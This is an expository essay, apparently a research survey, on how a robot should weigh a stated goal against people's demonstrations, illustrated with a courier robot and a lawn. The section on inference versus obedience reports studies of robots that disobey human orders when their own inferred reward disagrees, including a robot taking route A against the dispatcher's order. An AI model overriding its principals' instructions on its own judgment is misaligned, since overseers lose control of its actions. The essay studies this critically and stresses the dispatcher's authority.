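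The proof changes the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. In one example, it makes a tiny range of actions around the observed one a billion times more likely under certain rewards. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unrealistic, and prove a more optimistic result for better-behaved models:

expected squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average difference between the real and assumed behaviour

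The difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The paper includes a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

For false beliefs about how the world works, Hong and colleagues also bound the difference in behaviour. The bound depends on the *discount factor*, the fraction of its value that a reward keeps if it comes one step later. With five actions, rewards of at most 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 1,000 times the error in the person's beliefs. The guarantee is therefore reassuring in principle but too loose to be much use for a worker who is wrong about a fence.

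The experiments are more encouraging. In grid worlds, Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or who underestimated how often a move would go in the wrong direction. The error in the inferred reward grew less than proportionally with the difference in behaviour. They also trained a model to imitate the 10 Lunar Lander players. As they gradually moved the robot's assumptions from near-perfect play towards this imitation, the inferred reward steadily improved. But in each experiment the robot had to infer only one unknown number, such as the position of the landing pad, so there were few ways for the inference to go wrong.

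Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring errors by the distance between weights, because a very small reward and its opposite are close together but lead to opposite behaviour. Their own measure compares how two rewards rank all possible policies. It ranges from 0, when the rankings are identical, to at most 1, and at 0.5 the rewards are almost unrelated.

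By this measure, the Boltzmann model and every other continuous model of behaviour offer no useful guarantee. The error can come arbitrarily close to 1, no matter how slightly the observed policy differs from the assumed one. If the robot is slightly wrong about the person's discount factor, or about how actions affect the world, it can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

A reward can contain parts that cancel out, such as a bonus for entering a place and a matching charge for leaving it. With the right discount factor, they cancel exactly and have no effect on behaviour, so the robot can't tell how large they are. With a slightly different discount factor, a small fraction is left over, which can outweigh the rest of the reward if the parts are large enough.

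The courier's reward has only two features, minutes and lawns, so it can't have such hidden parts. Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the true reward is still among them. A robot that restricted its candidates for this reason might have none that takes wet grass into account.

The two papers are compatible, because Hong and colleagues mostly study average errors in small problems, while Skalse and Abate study worst cases over very large sets of rewards. The worst cases show that a good model of people doesn't guarantee a good inference, but they don't show how often bad inferences will occur.

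Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already proved that a robot with the wrong β for a Boltzmann demonstrator still ranks all policies correctly, because the wrong β only multiplies the learned reward by a constant. The proof assumes the robot knows the demonstrator's exact policy and learns from nothing else. If the robot also has a stated goal, β determines how much the walk counts against that goal. After one walk and an instruction tested on this site, the probability of L is 0.14 if the worker's β is 0.5, and the robot crosses the lawn. If β is 2, the probability is 0.75 and the robot goes round.

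### Repeated walks by one worker

The calculations so far have multiplied the evidence from each walk, as if the worker made a fresh choice every time. Real people are more consistent than that. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of someone who takes a slower route to work four days in a row. If we know that they want the fastest route, the Boltzmann rule still predicts that they will probably take it on day five, whereas most people would expect them to take the slower one again.

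Laidlaw and Dragan compared predictions with recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together. Although the goal of the game was known, the Boltzmann rule predicted the players' next actions no better than chance in any of three kitchens. Their alternative applies the exponential formula to whole policies instead of single runs, so in their model a person who makes a particular mistake once is likely to repeat it. This model predicted the players' actions almost as well as one trained on recordings of other people in the same kitchens. Laidlaw and Dragan didn't test whether it also helps to infer an unknown reward, but they expect it to.

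In the courier example, suppose the dispatcher tested "minimise time" on this site, so that the instruction favours T by 18.6 to 1. The same worker then walks round the lawn three times. If the walks are independent, they favour L by 8 × 8 × 8, or about 510 to 1. This outweighs the instruction, so the probability of L is 0.96.

Now suppose there is a 0.2 chance that the worker wrongly believes the lawn is closed and so always takes route B, whatever they want. Three walks in a row by route B then have a probability of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.119³ = 0.201 under T, and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.953³ = 0.89 under L. The walks therefore favour L by only 4.4 to 1. Combined with the instruction, this leaves the probability of L at 0.19, and the robot crosses the lawn.

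| Chance that the worker thinks the lawn is closed | Odds for L from three walks | Probability of L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 510 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 74 to 1 | 0.80 |
| 0.05 | 17 to 1 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 4.4 to 1 | 0.19 |

The robot goes round only if L is at least 40 percent probable, so a 7 percent chance of this one false belief is enough to reverse its decision.

Observing more walks wouldn't help. Under T, there is a 0.2 chance of the false belief, so a perfect record of going round always has a probability of at least 0.2, and the odds for L can never exceed 5 to 1. After ten walks they fall to 3.5 to 1, because a worker who cared about the lawn would sometimes cut across it by mistake, while one who believed it was closed never would. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar point about experts who are slightly mistaken about the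 objective: "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias."

Repetition by one person is therefore weak evidence against a carefully tested goal. It helps rule out slips, but a false belief, a handcart or hay fever would produce the same walk every time. How the goal was tested also matters. If the dispatcher had tested the instruction only where there was no lawn, the same three walks would raise the probability of L to 0.82, even with the 0.2 chance of a false belief.

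Walks by different people are better evidence if their mistakes are independent. If three workers each have a separate 0.2 chance of believing that the lawn is closed, and each walks round once, the likelihood ratio for L is 35 to 1 and L's probability is 0.65. If all three read the same out-of-date sign, L's probability is 0.19 again.

The robot can learn more by removing the rival explanation. If someone tells the original worker that the lawn is open, and the worker believes this but still walks round the lawn a fourth time, the probability of L rises from 0.19 to 0.66.

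## The argument for correcting the goal, premise by premise

The case for letting a worker's walk correct the dispatcher's instruction rests on four premises:

1. A stated goal is evidence of what its author wants and doesn't define it.
2. A demonstration is evidence about the same intended reward.
3. In the contested situation, the demonstration is the more reliable of the two.
4. The machine can tell when premise 3 holds.

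If all four are true, the machine should correct the goal in those situations. Each premise faces a serious objection.

### Goals as commitments

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent might buy a nonrefundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which the traveller wanted to avoid but didn't rule out. If the stated goal defined what the traveller wanted, this ticket would count as a success. Here it makes sense to treat the stated goal as evidence of what the traveller wanted, because the traveller didn't think to mention layovers.

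But people also state goals to restrain themselves later. *Be Happy*, an article on behavioural public policy, mentions dieters who empty the house of ice cream and put the cookies out of sight on the top shelf. Suppose one of them tells a kitchen robot never to serve cookies in the evening, then asks for one at nine o'clock. If the robot treated the request as a correction, the instruction would be useless, because the dieter gave it to guard against such requests.

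The robot can still treat the instruction as evidence if its observation model allows for temptation. Suppose the dieter would ask for a cookie on 80 percent of evenings if they wanted to keep to the diet, and on 95 percent if they didn't. One request is then only about 1.2 times as likely from a dieter who wants to drop the diet as from one who wants to keep to it, and ten independent requests are less than 6 times as likely. The dieter also gave the instruction with these evenings in mind, which makes it strong evidence that they want to keep to the diet.

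A promise to somebody else is harder to fit into this scheme. If the dispatcher has signed a contract to deliver within five minutes, route B breaks it, whatever the dispatcher or the worker would now prefer. The robot could include keeping the contract in the intended reward, but only the customer can release the dispatcher from the contract, however many demonstrations go round the lawn.

Another objection is that a settled reward may not exist, in which case the goal can't be evidence of one. People's preferences vary with context, wording and the number of options. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* describes a continuing debate about whether preferences exist before a choice or people construct them as they choose.

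In a blog post, *Learning “known” information when the information is not actually known*, Stuart Armstrong imagines an AI that asks someone what they really want. The person answers "money" and confirms that they are sure. If the AI assumes that people know their true reward, it has nothing more to ask and starts maximising money. Armstrong thinks people have a collection of partial models that give clear preferences in ordinary situations, and that somebody has to construct the true reward from these. An AI that assumed this would keep asking questions, such as whether the person would still want a lot of money if they couldn't buy anything and everyone despised them.

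This objection doesn't support the idea that the stated goal defines what the person wants, since "money" is an even worse definition if the person hasn't worked out what they want. But it changes what the robot is estimating. If the dispatcher has never thought about lawns, there is no hidden lawn penalty to discover, and the probability of L is a prediction of what the dispatcher would decide after thinking about them. That decision might depend on how the question is worded, which is a reason for the robot to be less confident than the calculations suggest.

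### Weakness of will

*Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who says she wants avocado toast but almost always eats cake. She may like cake and have mentioned toast only to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily and choose cake in moments of weakness. In the second case, her behavior is a poor guide to the reward she would endorse.

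Economists used to treat choices as a direct measure of what is good for people. *Debiasing or regularisation?* recounts how behavioural research then showed that people's choices are systematically inconsistent and depend on things irrelevant to their welfare. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008), in *How are Preferences Revealed?*, therefore distinguish *revealed preferences*, which would make sense of a person's behaviour, from *normative preferences*, which represent the person's actual interests. They report that 70 percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41 percent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but failed to quit.

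Weakness of will can produce this pattern even in someone who calculates perfectly. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, an investment costs 4 units of well-being and brings 6 units one period later. The person counts everything after the present at half its value. Well in advance, the investment looks worth −2 + 3 = 1, so they plan to make it. When the time comes, it looks worth −4 + 3 = −1, so they don't invest. A machine would infer that they want to invest if it learned only from their plans, and that they don't if it learned only from their behaviour. More observations of the same kind wouldn't settle which preference should count, because that requires a normative assumption, as in the identification problem.

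Beshears and colleagues list five circumstances in which choices are especially likely to depart from people's interests. Each could also affect a demonstration:

| Warning sign | Evidence from economics | In the courier example |
|---|---|---|
| The person accepted a default | At four companies, 25 to 43 percent of new employees joined a savings plan if they had to sign up, and 86 to 96 percent if they had to opt out | The worker followed the satnav |
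| The choice was complicated | Every ten funds added to a savings plan went with a fall in participation of 1.5 to 2 percentage points | The site has dozens of paths |
| The person had little experience | New credit card holders paid about four times the fees of experienced ones | It was the worker's first day |
| Somebody was selling something | Funds that track the same share index charge fees that differ about tenfold | A café on route B advertises to couriers |
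| Costs and benefits came at different times | People plan to save more and then don't | The worker saved effort now and left the customer waiting |

The same problem arises when machines learn from habits. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl out of reach.

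In their model, a person views one item after another. After each item, there is some chance that an impulse makes them view the next one without thinking. Otherwise the reflective part of the person decides, and leaves if it has had enough. Kleinberg and colleagues count what the reflective part wants as the person's actual preferences. Suppose the person wants four items on average and gets 1.5 units of benefit from each. Each item viewed, wanted or not, also takes time that would be worth 1 unit elsewhere. The averages are then:

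| Chance that impulse decides | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 7 | −1 |

The person views more and more items while getting less and less out of them. In the last row, a person who could foresee the result wouldn't open the app. This is the model's explanation for why heavy users suddenly quit. A person with no impulses who wanted 5.5 items would gain 2.75, but a platform that measures only viewing couldn't distinguish them from the person in the third row, who gains 0.5.

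People can correct such a machine by deliberately changing their behavior. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) considers a listener who wants calm music while working but tends to let other music play longer. The recommender has no incentive to offer calm music until the listener deliberately chooses the other music less often.

That kind of deliberate behaviour is closer to a demonstration than Alice's breakfasts are, since she doesn't eat cake to teach anyone. The second premise is therefore safer for demonstrations that people mean a machine to learn from than for records of their habits. Timing also matters, because Alice is more likely to choose the toast if she shows a robot tonight what to serve tomorrow. In the courier example, someone giving in to temptation would take the shortcut, so the detour, which adds two minutes of walking, is hard to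 explain as weakness of will.

Beshears and colleagues would still use behaviour as evidence, but they recommend giving more weight to experienced and well-informed people, making people choose actively instead of accepting a default, and averaging over many people if their errors are likely to cancel out. They think people's statements about their own goals should also be given some weight. If that's right, a machine shouldn't discard the dispatcher's instruction just because somebody's behaviour contradicts it.

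### Who was better placed to know

The worker can see the lawn, and the dispatcher may never have thought about it. But the dispatcher may know things that nobody could learn from a single delivery, such as that the parcel contains urgent medicine or that the owner plans to dig up the lawn next week. In that case the dispatcher would be better informed than the worker, and walking around the lawn would be a well-meant mistake.

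Ellis and Huang tested how well people's choices and their written instructions predict what they choose later. They had 267 American adults choose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, write instructions for an AI agent, and then choose from 13 new pairs. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 predicted 74 percent of the later choices when given only a participant's first 13 choices, 71 percent when given only the instructions, and 65 percent when given no information about the participant. Two of a participant's choices on the harder questions were enough for the model to match the accuracy it reached with the instructions.

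The two copies disagreed on 25 percent of the questions. Since each question had two possible answers, exactly one copy was right each time they disagreed. A three-point advantage overall means the choices were right in about 56 percent of the disagreements and the instructions in about 44 percent. This narrowly supports the third premise.

The experiment favoured the instructions in one way, because participants wrote them with their choices in view, for questions much like those they had just answered. A goal that somebody wrote without thinking of lawns should be a worse guide to what to do at a lawn. But the scoring favoured the choices, because Ellis and Huang judged both sources by how well they predicted later choices. A mistake that a participant made consistently would therefore count in favour of the copy that had been given those choices.

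This affects how to interpret one of Ellis and Huang's main findings. Some people prefer a sure prize to an 80 percent chance of a larger one, but prefer a 20 percent chance of the larger prize to a 25 percent chance of the smaller. The second choice divides both probabilities by four, which under standard theory shouldn't change anyone's preference. Among participants who showed no such reversals, the two copies did about equally well. Each additional reversal lowered the accuracy of the instructions by 4.1 percentage points and the accuracy of the choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who make these reversals have more complex preferences that are harder to put into words. But if the reversals are errors that the participants would want to avoid, the instructions could predict their behavior less accurately and still be the better guide to what they want.

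How specific a statement is also affects its value as evidence. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed data from 1,396 people who said how important seven qualities of AI responses, such as factuality and creativity, were to them and then rated 29,347 responses. People who gave a quality high priority favoured responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text-based measure of it. Concrete requests were more informative. Length counted for less in the ratings of people who had asked for brevity, even in a previous conversation, and for more among those who had asked for longer answers.

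The apparent contradiction may therefore come from how the machine measures the goal. Suppose "delivery time" ends when the customer has the parcel, and route A crosses a lawn to a locked side door. The worker who took route B was following the instruction, and the robot was wrong to stop timing when it reached the wall. Correcting the goal would then teach the robot to avoid lawns for no reason.

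### When inference beats obedience

Even if demonstrations are usually more reliable, a machine has to recognise the cases where they aren't. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) study a simple version of this problem. At each step, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot can obey or do something else. They share a reward function, a weighted sum of features, but only the person knows the weights, and the person sometimes gives the wrong order.

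A blindly obedient robot follows every order. Another robot might estimate the weights from all the orders so far and take the action that is best by its estimate. Milli and colleagues call the extra reward that this second robot expects to earn, compared with following the orders, its *autonomy advantage*. They prove that the advantage is never negative if the robot has the right model of the person and plans with the average weights under its posterior. The robot can always follow the order, so it departs from it only when it expects to do better. Such a robot always obeys if and only if the person never makes mistakes.

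Suppose the dispatcher radios the courier robot a route for each delivery, A on Monday and B on Tuesday. With β = 1 and no other evidence, the probability of L after both orders is 0.30. The robot therefore disobeys on Tuesday and takes route A, because doing so has a 70 percent chance of gaining 2 points of reward and a 30 percent chance of losing 3, for an average gain of about 0.5.

Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of problem with 10 actions, 10 features and random weights. They set the person's β to the equivalent of 0.5. Their robot used the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, the weights that make the orders so far most probable, with no prior. It earned more than an obedient robot. As its advantage grew towards the maximum possible, its obedience fell until it followed orders only when they were the best available. Less rational people left more room for improvement in the end,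 but they gave noisier evidence, so the robot took longer to learn.

These results depend on the robot having the right features. Suppose it rained on Tuesday and the dispatcher ordered route B to protect the wet grass. A robot with no feature for rain would still disobey and damage the lawn. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed more than they should have and could do worse than blindly obedient ones. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than robots with only the right ones, but their advantage over blindly obedient robots still eventually reached the maximum. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few. The drawback, which Bobu and colleagues expect, is that a richer model also allows more wrong explanations.

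A wrong β makes no difference to the maximum-likelihood robot, because it only rescales the estimated weights. But it can change what a robot using the full posterior does, since β determines how much weight the orders get relative to the prior. That robot then loses its guarantee of doing at least as well as an obedient one. The maximum-likelihood robot is unaffected only because all its evidence comes from one person, and it would lose that protection if it also had to weigh evidence from a worker's walks.

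To detect missing features, the robot can check whether its features could explain the orders it receives. Suppose its only feature is minutes, and the routes take 4, 5 or 6 minutes. Whatever weight it gives minutes, the 5-minute route is never the single best, so if the dispatcher orders it, either the dispatcher made a mistake or the robot is missing something. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey its first ten orders and check whether the weights estimated from each order alone would have led to the ordered action. A robot with the right features should nearly always pass this test. If the robot failed too often, it kept obeying. This robot earned more than one without the test when features were missing, and did just as well when none were. But the test wouldn't detect the missing rain feature in the courier example, because L fully explains an order to take route B.

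Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. It isn't obvious how this applies when a demonstration conflicts with a goal. Each order in their model is about the present situation, whereas the dispatcher may have given the instruction with another site in mind. If the worker is allowed to direct the robot and waves it round the lawn, obedience could just as well mean taking route B.

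The machine can't reliably ask people which source to trust, either. Ellis and Huang had participants choose whether an AI agent acting for them should see their past choices or their instructions. Excluding ties, 56 percent picked the source that was better for them, which was not significantly more than chance. Language models also differ in which source they follow. When the two sources led to different predictions and the model saw both, Claude followed the instructions 67 percent of the time, although they were right in only about 44 percent of those cases. GPT-5.4 followed them in 49 percent of the cases where its own predictions conflicted.

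The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. A machine can sometimes find out where the dispatcher tested the goal or how well the worker does on other streets, but it can't rule out explanations for the conflict that it hasn't considered.

### The authority to change the goal

Even if all four premises hold, they don't establish who may change the goal when the dispatcher and the worker are different people. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual mode by accident. The child's action is poor evidence of how the car should drive, but even a child who judged speed well wouldn't have the right to take control. Similarly, the worker might understand what the dispatcher wants better than the instruction conveys and still have no authority to change the company's delivery policy.

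The robot's reason for paying attention to the worker matters. If the walk is evidence of what the dispatcher wants, the dispatcher's considered answer should normally settle the matter. But if the worker lives next to the lawn and has a claim of their own, the two people may want different things. A single posterior over T and L would then hide a disagreement that somebody has to resolve, perhaps by negotiation or under the company's rules.

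Beshears and colleagues discuss a similar problem, in which governments believe they know citizens' interests better than the citizens' own choices reveal. They compare government's proper role to that of a doctor, who advises patients and even makes some decisions for them, but only with authority the patients have delegated. They argue that governments should give such advice only when different measures of people's interests tend to agree, that people must remain free to ignore it, and that governments should not intervene when the measures conflict.

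Following this model, the robot would tell the dispatcher that workers avoid the lawn and propose adding a penalty for crossing it. Making the change unless the dispatcher objects might not be enough, because a busy dispatcher might never look at the proposal. The savings plans in the table show how powerful a default can be. Beshears and colleagues describe a firm that instead required new employees to decide within 30 days whether to join its plan. About 95 percent did so, though some needed repeated reminders. Asking the dispatcher to choose between T and L would likewise make it clear that the decision was the dispatcher's, though it would take some of the dispatcher's time.

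### Rules and cases

The philosopher Nelson Goodman addressed a similar problem in 1955 when he asked what justifies the rules of logical inference. He answered that we change a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. He wrote that the resulting agreement is "the only justification needed for either". In the courier example, the instruction corresponds to the rule and the walk to the inference, and we may have to change the instruction or reject the walk.

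Goodman gives no formula for deciding whether to change the rule or the judgment. The choice depends on which we are more reluctant to give up, whereas the Bayesian robot compares probabilities. There may also be a deeper difference over whether there is an intended reward to discover. The encyclopedia.com entry *Reflective Equilibrium* distinguishes two readings of Goodman. On the first, mutual adjustment is only a method, so there could still be an intended reward that both the instruction and the walk are evidence of. On the second, once rules and judgments agree, they are justified by definition. The robot would then have no further fact to discover, much as in Armstrong's picture, where somebody has to construct the reward.

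The philosopher Stephen Stich rejects Goodman's proposal as a way of deciding which system of reasoning is best. One reason to doubt it is that people can too easily agree on something wrong. For example, a careless dispatcher and a careless worker might both be happy for the robot to drive through a neighbour's flower bed.

John Rawls later applied Goodman's idea to ethics and restricted which judgments should enter the process. Knight explains in *Reflective Equilibrium* that Rawls wanted judgments from people who are reasonably well informed, aren't frightened or upset, and don't stand to gain or lose from the answer. These conditions are sensible for demonstrations too. A worker who knows the site, isn't in a hurry and doesn't have hay fever is a better guide to what the robot should do.

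Rawls also allowed us to discard judgments in which we have little confidence. Critics reply that this may discard the very judgments that would have corrected a distorted view. Knight gives the example of someone with far-right commitments who still feels hesitant sympathy for equality and liberty. A robot runs the same risk when it discards a demonstration because none of its candidate rewards explains it.

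Norman Daniels, who developed Rawls's method, added that a background theory gives a principle extra support only if it doesn't rest on the same judgments that already support the principle. Suppose the robot infers that the worker is reliable from the fact that they avoided the lawn, and then uses this reliability to give their walk more weight against the instruction. By Daniels's standard, the robot has no new support for L, because it has counted the same walk twice.

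## Staying uncertain when the sources cannot be reconciled

After the robot has checked the test records and the worker's habits, the instruction and the walk may still imply different rewards. Its model of the dispatcher or of the worker is then probably wrong, but it can't tell which. Multiplying the likelihoods is risky here because doing so assumes that both models are right.

### False confidence from multiplying

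Suppose the dispatcher tested "minimise time" on this site, and the robot assumes that both the dispatcher and the worker are very careful, with β = 10. The evidence then has these probabilities:

| | If T is intended | If L is intended |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction | Almost 1 | 1 in 11 trillion |
| The walk | 1 in 490 million | Almost 1 |
| Both | 1 in 490 million | 1 in 11 trillion |

Each hypothesis makes one of the two observations almost impossible. But normalising preserves only the ratio between the hypotheses' probabilities, which favours T by 22,000 to 1. The robot therefore assigns T a probability of 99.995 percent, even though the walk should almost never happen if T is true. With β = 1, the same evidence gives T a probability of only 70 percent.

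One remedy is to estimate β along with the reward, as Bobu and colleagues do. If the robot starts out thinking β is equally likely to be 1 or 10 for both people, the conflict makes 10 very unlikely, and the probability of T falls back to 70 percent. This works when the mistake looks like carelessness, but not if the dispatcher wrote the instruction carefully and believed that a fence closed off the lawn, because no value of β describes that mistake.

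Krasheninnikov and colleagues agree that more realistic models of people would help, but think a perfect model is very hard to get. So they look for a way to combine two rewards when at least one source is confidently wrong. When the sources conflict, the machine should become less certain.

### Four flights

In their example, an assistant has to book a flight for Alice. She asks for the shortest flight, but she has usually preferred cheaper ones. The assistant translates her request into weights of −1 per dollar and −9 per hour, and her past choices into −9 per dollar and −1 per hour.

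| Fare | Hours | Score from her request | Score from her past choices | Score from the average weights | Best if an hour is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 9 | −82 | −18 | −50 | Under $0.25 |
| $2 | 5 | −47 | −23 | −35 | $0.25 to $1.33 |
| $6 | 2 | −24 | −56 | −40 | $1.33 to $3 |
| $9 | 1 | −18 | −82 | −50 | Over $3 |

Her request implies that an hour is worth $9 to her, while her past choices imply 11 cents. Averaging the two sets of weights gives −5 for both price and time. The $2 flight then ranks first, although it doesn't under either source alone. It could be a reasonable compromise, but the result depends on the arbitrary scale of the weights. If we multiply both weights from her past choices by ten, they still give the same ranking, but the $1 flight now ranks first under the average.

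The product rule adds false confidence to the compromise. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' version assumes that each source reports Alice's true weights plus bell-shaped (Gaussian) noise with a standard deviation of 1. The combined belief is again centred at −5 and −5, with a standard deviation of 0.71 for each weight, the same as if the sources had agreed perfectly. The $2 flight then has a 92 percent chance of being best, and the $6 flight has an 8 percent chance. The chance that Alice wants either the flight that fits her request or the one that fits her past choices is about 1 in 250,000.

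### Mixing instead of multiplying

The assistant could instead *mix* the two beliefs by taking a weighted average of their probabilities. Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mixtures and Products for Ensemble Aggregation*, compare a mixture to a logical "or" and a product to a logical "and". A mixture keeps any possibility that is plausible under either source, whereas in a product, a very low probability from either source can rule a possibility out.

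For the courier with β = 10, the instruction alone makes L almost impossible and the walk alone makes it almost certain, so an even mixture gives 0.5. With β = 1, the two probabilities are 0.05 and 0.89, and the mixture gives 0.47, which is high enough that the robot goes round the lawn. Multiplying the probabilities and renormalizing gives 0.30, and the robot goes across.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) explains that the right way to combine two sources depends on how they are related. Suppose a claim about "Cambridge" has a 30 percent chance of being true of the English city and an 80 percent chance of being true of the one in Massachusetts. If the speaker is equally likely to mean either, the claim's probability is the average, 55 percent. Now suppose two well-calibrated models start from even odds, examine independent evidence about the same case,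 and each report 80 percent. Multiplying their odds gives the right answer, 94 percent, while averaging would leave it at 80. Averaging therefore suits a robot that thinks only one of its sources applies here, and multiplying suits one that has good reason to trust both.

A well-known example from Lotfi Zadeh shows how much the answers can differ. One source gives A a probability of 0.9 and C 0.1, and the other gives B 0.9 and C 0.1. Multiplying the probabilities makes C certain, although both sources rated it unlikely. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several alternatives. One leaves the question almost entirely open, assigning 0.01 to C and 0.99 to "A, B or C".

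The veto can be right, though. In an example from *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a monster is hiding under one of three beds. One expert all but rules out the first bed, another all but rules out the second, and each divides the remaining probability evenly between the other two beds. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities preserves both vetoes and puts 94.6 percent on the third bed. Mixing, which averages the probabilities themselves, gives it 49.98 percent. If both experts have good reasons, the higher figure is more sensible.

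Mixing also fails to raise confidence when independent sources agree. If two independent workers walk round the lawn and the instruction gives no evidence about it, each walk alone makes L 89 percent probable. Multiplying raises this to 98 percent, while mixing leaves it at 89. For Alice, an even mixture splits nearly all the probability equally between the $1 and $9 flights, leaving almost none for the two in between.

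### Requirements for a combined belief

Krasheninnikov and colleagues started from what a machine would do with the combined belief. It has to earn some reward now, find out more about what the person wants, and remain able to act on what it finds out. This led them to four requirements:

- Independent errors: the belief should include every reward that takes each of its weights from one source or the other, since a source may be wrong about one feature and right about the rest. For Alice, this adds the weights (−1, −1) and (−9, −9).
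- Intermediate trade-offs: the belief should include every trade-off between those of the two sources. The assistant would then consider all four flights and could ask Alice about them.
- Informativeness: where the sources lead to the same behaviour, the belief should too.
- Balance: the behaviours that the two sources favour should be about equally probable.

Informativeness comes in three strengths. The strong version applies to each feature separately: if both sources lead to the same amount of a feature, every reward in the belief must also lead to that amount. The medium version applies only when the sources lead to the same behaviour on every feature. The weak version applies only when all the rewards in the first requirement lead to the same behaviour on every feature.

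The first and third requirements conflict. Suppose both sources lead the courier robot to the front door. A strongly informative belief would include no reward that sends the robot to the side door, so the robot would not ask the dispatcher a pointless question. But if both sources are wrong, whether through the same mistake or separate ones, the robot has ruled out the right answer. A belief that guards against such mistakes has to include some rewards that send the robot to the side door, so it gives less guidance about what to do.

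### Multitask Inverse Reward Design

Krasheninnikov and colleagues' algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), combines the behaviours that the two rewards lead to, not their weights. Like inverse reward design, it assumes that each reward produces nearly optimal behaviour in the training environment, but it allows the two rewards to be right for different tasks. It generates each candidate for the intended reward in three steps:

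1. Draw a random number b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of trajectories. For each one, pursue the first source's reward with probability b, and otherwise pursue the second's.
3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find the single reward that best explains the whole set, as if one person had demonstrated all of it.

Repeating these steps gives a collection of rewards, which is the combined belief. In the experiments, b had a distribution that favours extreme values, with about 41 percent of draws below 0.1 or above 0.9, so many of the sets came almost entirely from one source.

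In the courier example, suppose seven of ten simulated deliveries cross the lawn and three go around it. If β is 1 and each minute subtracts one point, a lawn penalty of 1.15 points would reproduce this ratio. The candidate therefore lies between T, which has no lawn penalty, and L, which has a penalty of 5.

The inverse reinforcement learning method in the third step finds a reward whose behaviour has the same average features as the simulated trajectories. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use this to prove that every candidate leads to behaviour between those of the two sources:

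average features = α × (average features from source 1) + (1 − α) × (average features from source 2)

Here α is between 0 and 1. If the sources lead to the same amount of some feature, every candidate must lead to that amount too, so MIRD is informative in the strong sense. Adding the two rewards doesn't guarantee this. Suppose routes A and B both keep the parcel dry, while a third route takes five minutes, cuts across a corner of the lawn and passes under a sprinkler. The sum of the two rewards might favour the third route as a compromise, although both sources would have kept the parcel dry.

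The theorem also implies that, whatever Alice really wants, following any one of MIRD's candidates is on average no worse than following the worse of her request and her past choices. This is because the total reward is a weighted sum of features, so a blend of two behaviours earns the same blend of their rewards, which can't be less than the lower of the two.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this the best possible bound, but it is modest. If an hour really is worth $9 to Alice, the bound still allows the assistant to book the $1 flight, which scores −82, when the compromise would have scored −47. The bound also applies only to an agent that follows one candidate, not to one that plans with the average of all the candidates.

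The flight example also shows another weakness of MIRD. Suppose a simulated set contains the $1 and $9 flights equally often and almost never the other two. The middle flights have the lowest totals of dollars plus hours, so a weighted sum can favour both extremes only if it gives dollars and hours positive weight. MIRD would infer that Alice likes paying more and flying longer. That reward reproduces the mixed behaviour for these four flights but would lead to terrible choices from another list.

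MIRD therefore fails the requirement about independent errors, and it also fails the one about intermediate trade-offs when the sources disagree on more than one feature. A variant called MIRD-IF, for "independent features", satisfies both. In the second step, it draws rewards from all combinations of the two sources' weights instead of just the two originals. For Alice, this includes (−1, −1), which leads to the $2 flight. However, MIRD-IF is informative only in the weak sense. The number of combinations also doubles with each feature on which the sources differ, so 20 such features give more than a million.

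### Keeping options open

A robot that is unsure what people want should avoid making some of the possibilities unreachable. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because of a mistake in its reward. Correcting the reward afterwards doesn't repair the equipment. Their method, *attainable utility preservation*, gives the robot a set of additional rewards and penalises actions that change how well it could pursue them:

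adjusted reward = stated reward − λ × (total change in attainable rewards) / (total attainable if it does nothing)

λ determines how cautious the robot is. The additional rewards can be random, because actions such as breaking a machine interfere with many goals. In simple grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects that nobody had told the robot to avoid.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues adapted this method to an uncertain robot. They replaced the random rewards with samples from the combined belief and counted only losses. They also applied the penalty when the robot chooses its next action, not when it evaluates a whole plan. The robot can then start a plan that eventually requires an irreversible step and pause just before that step.

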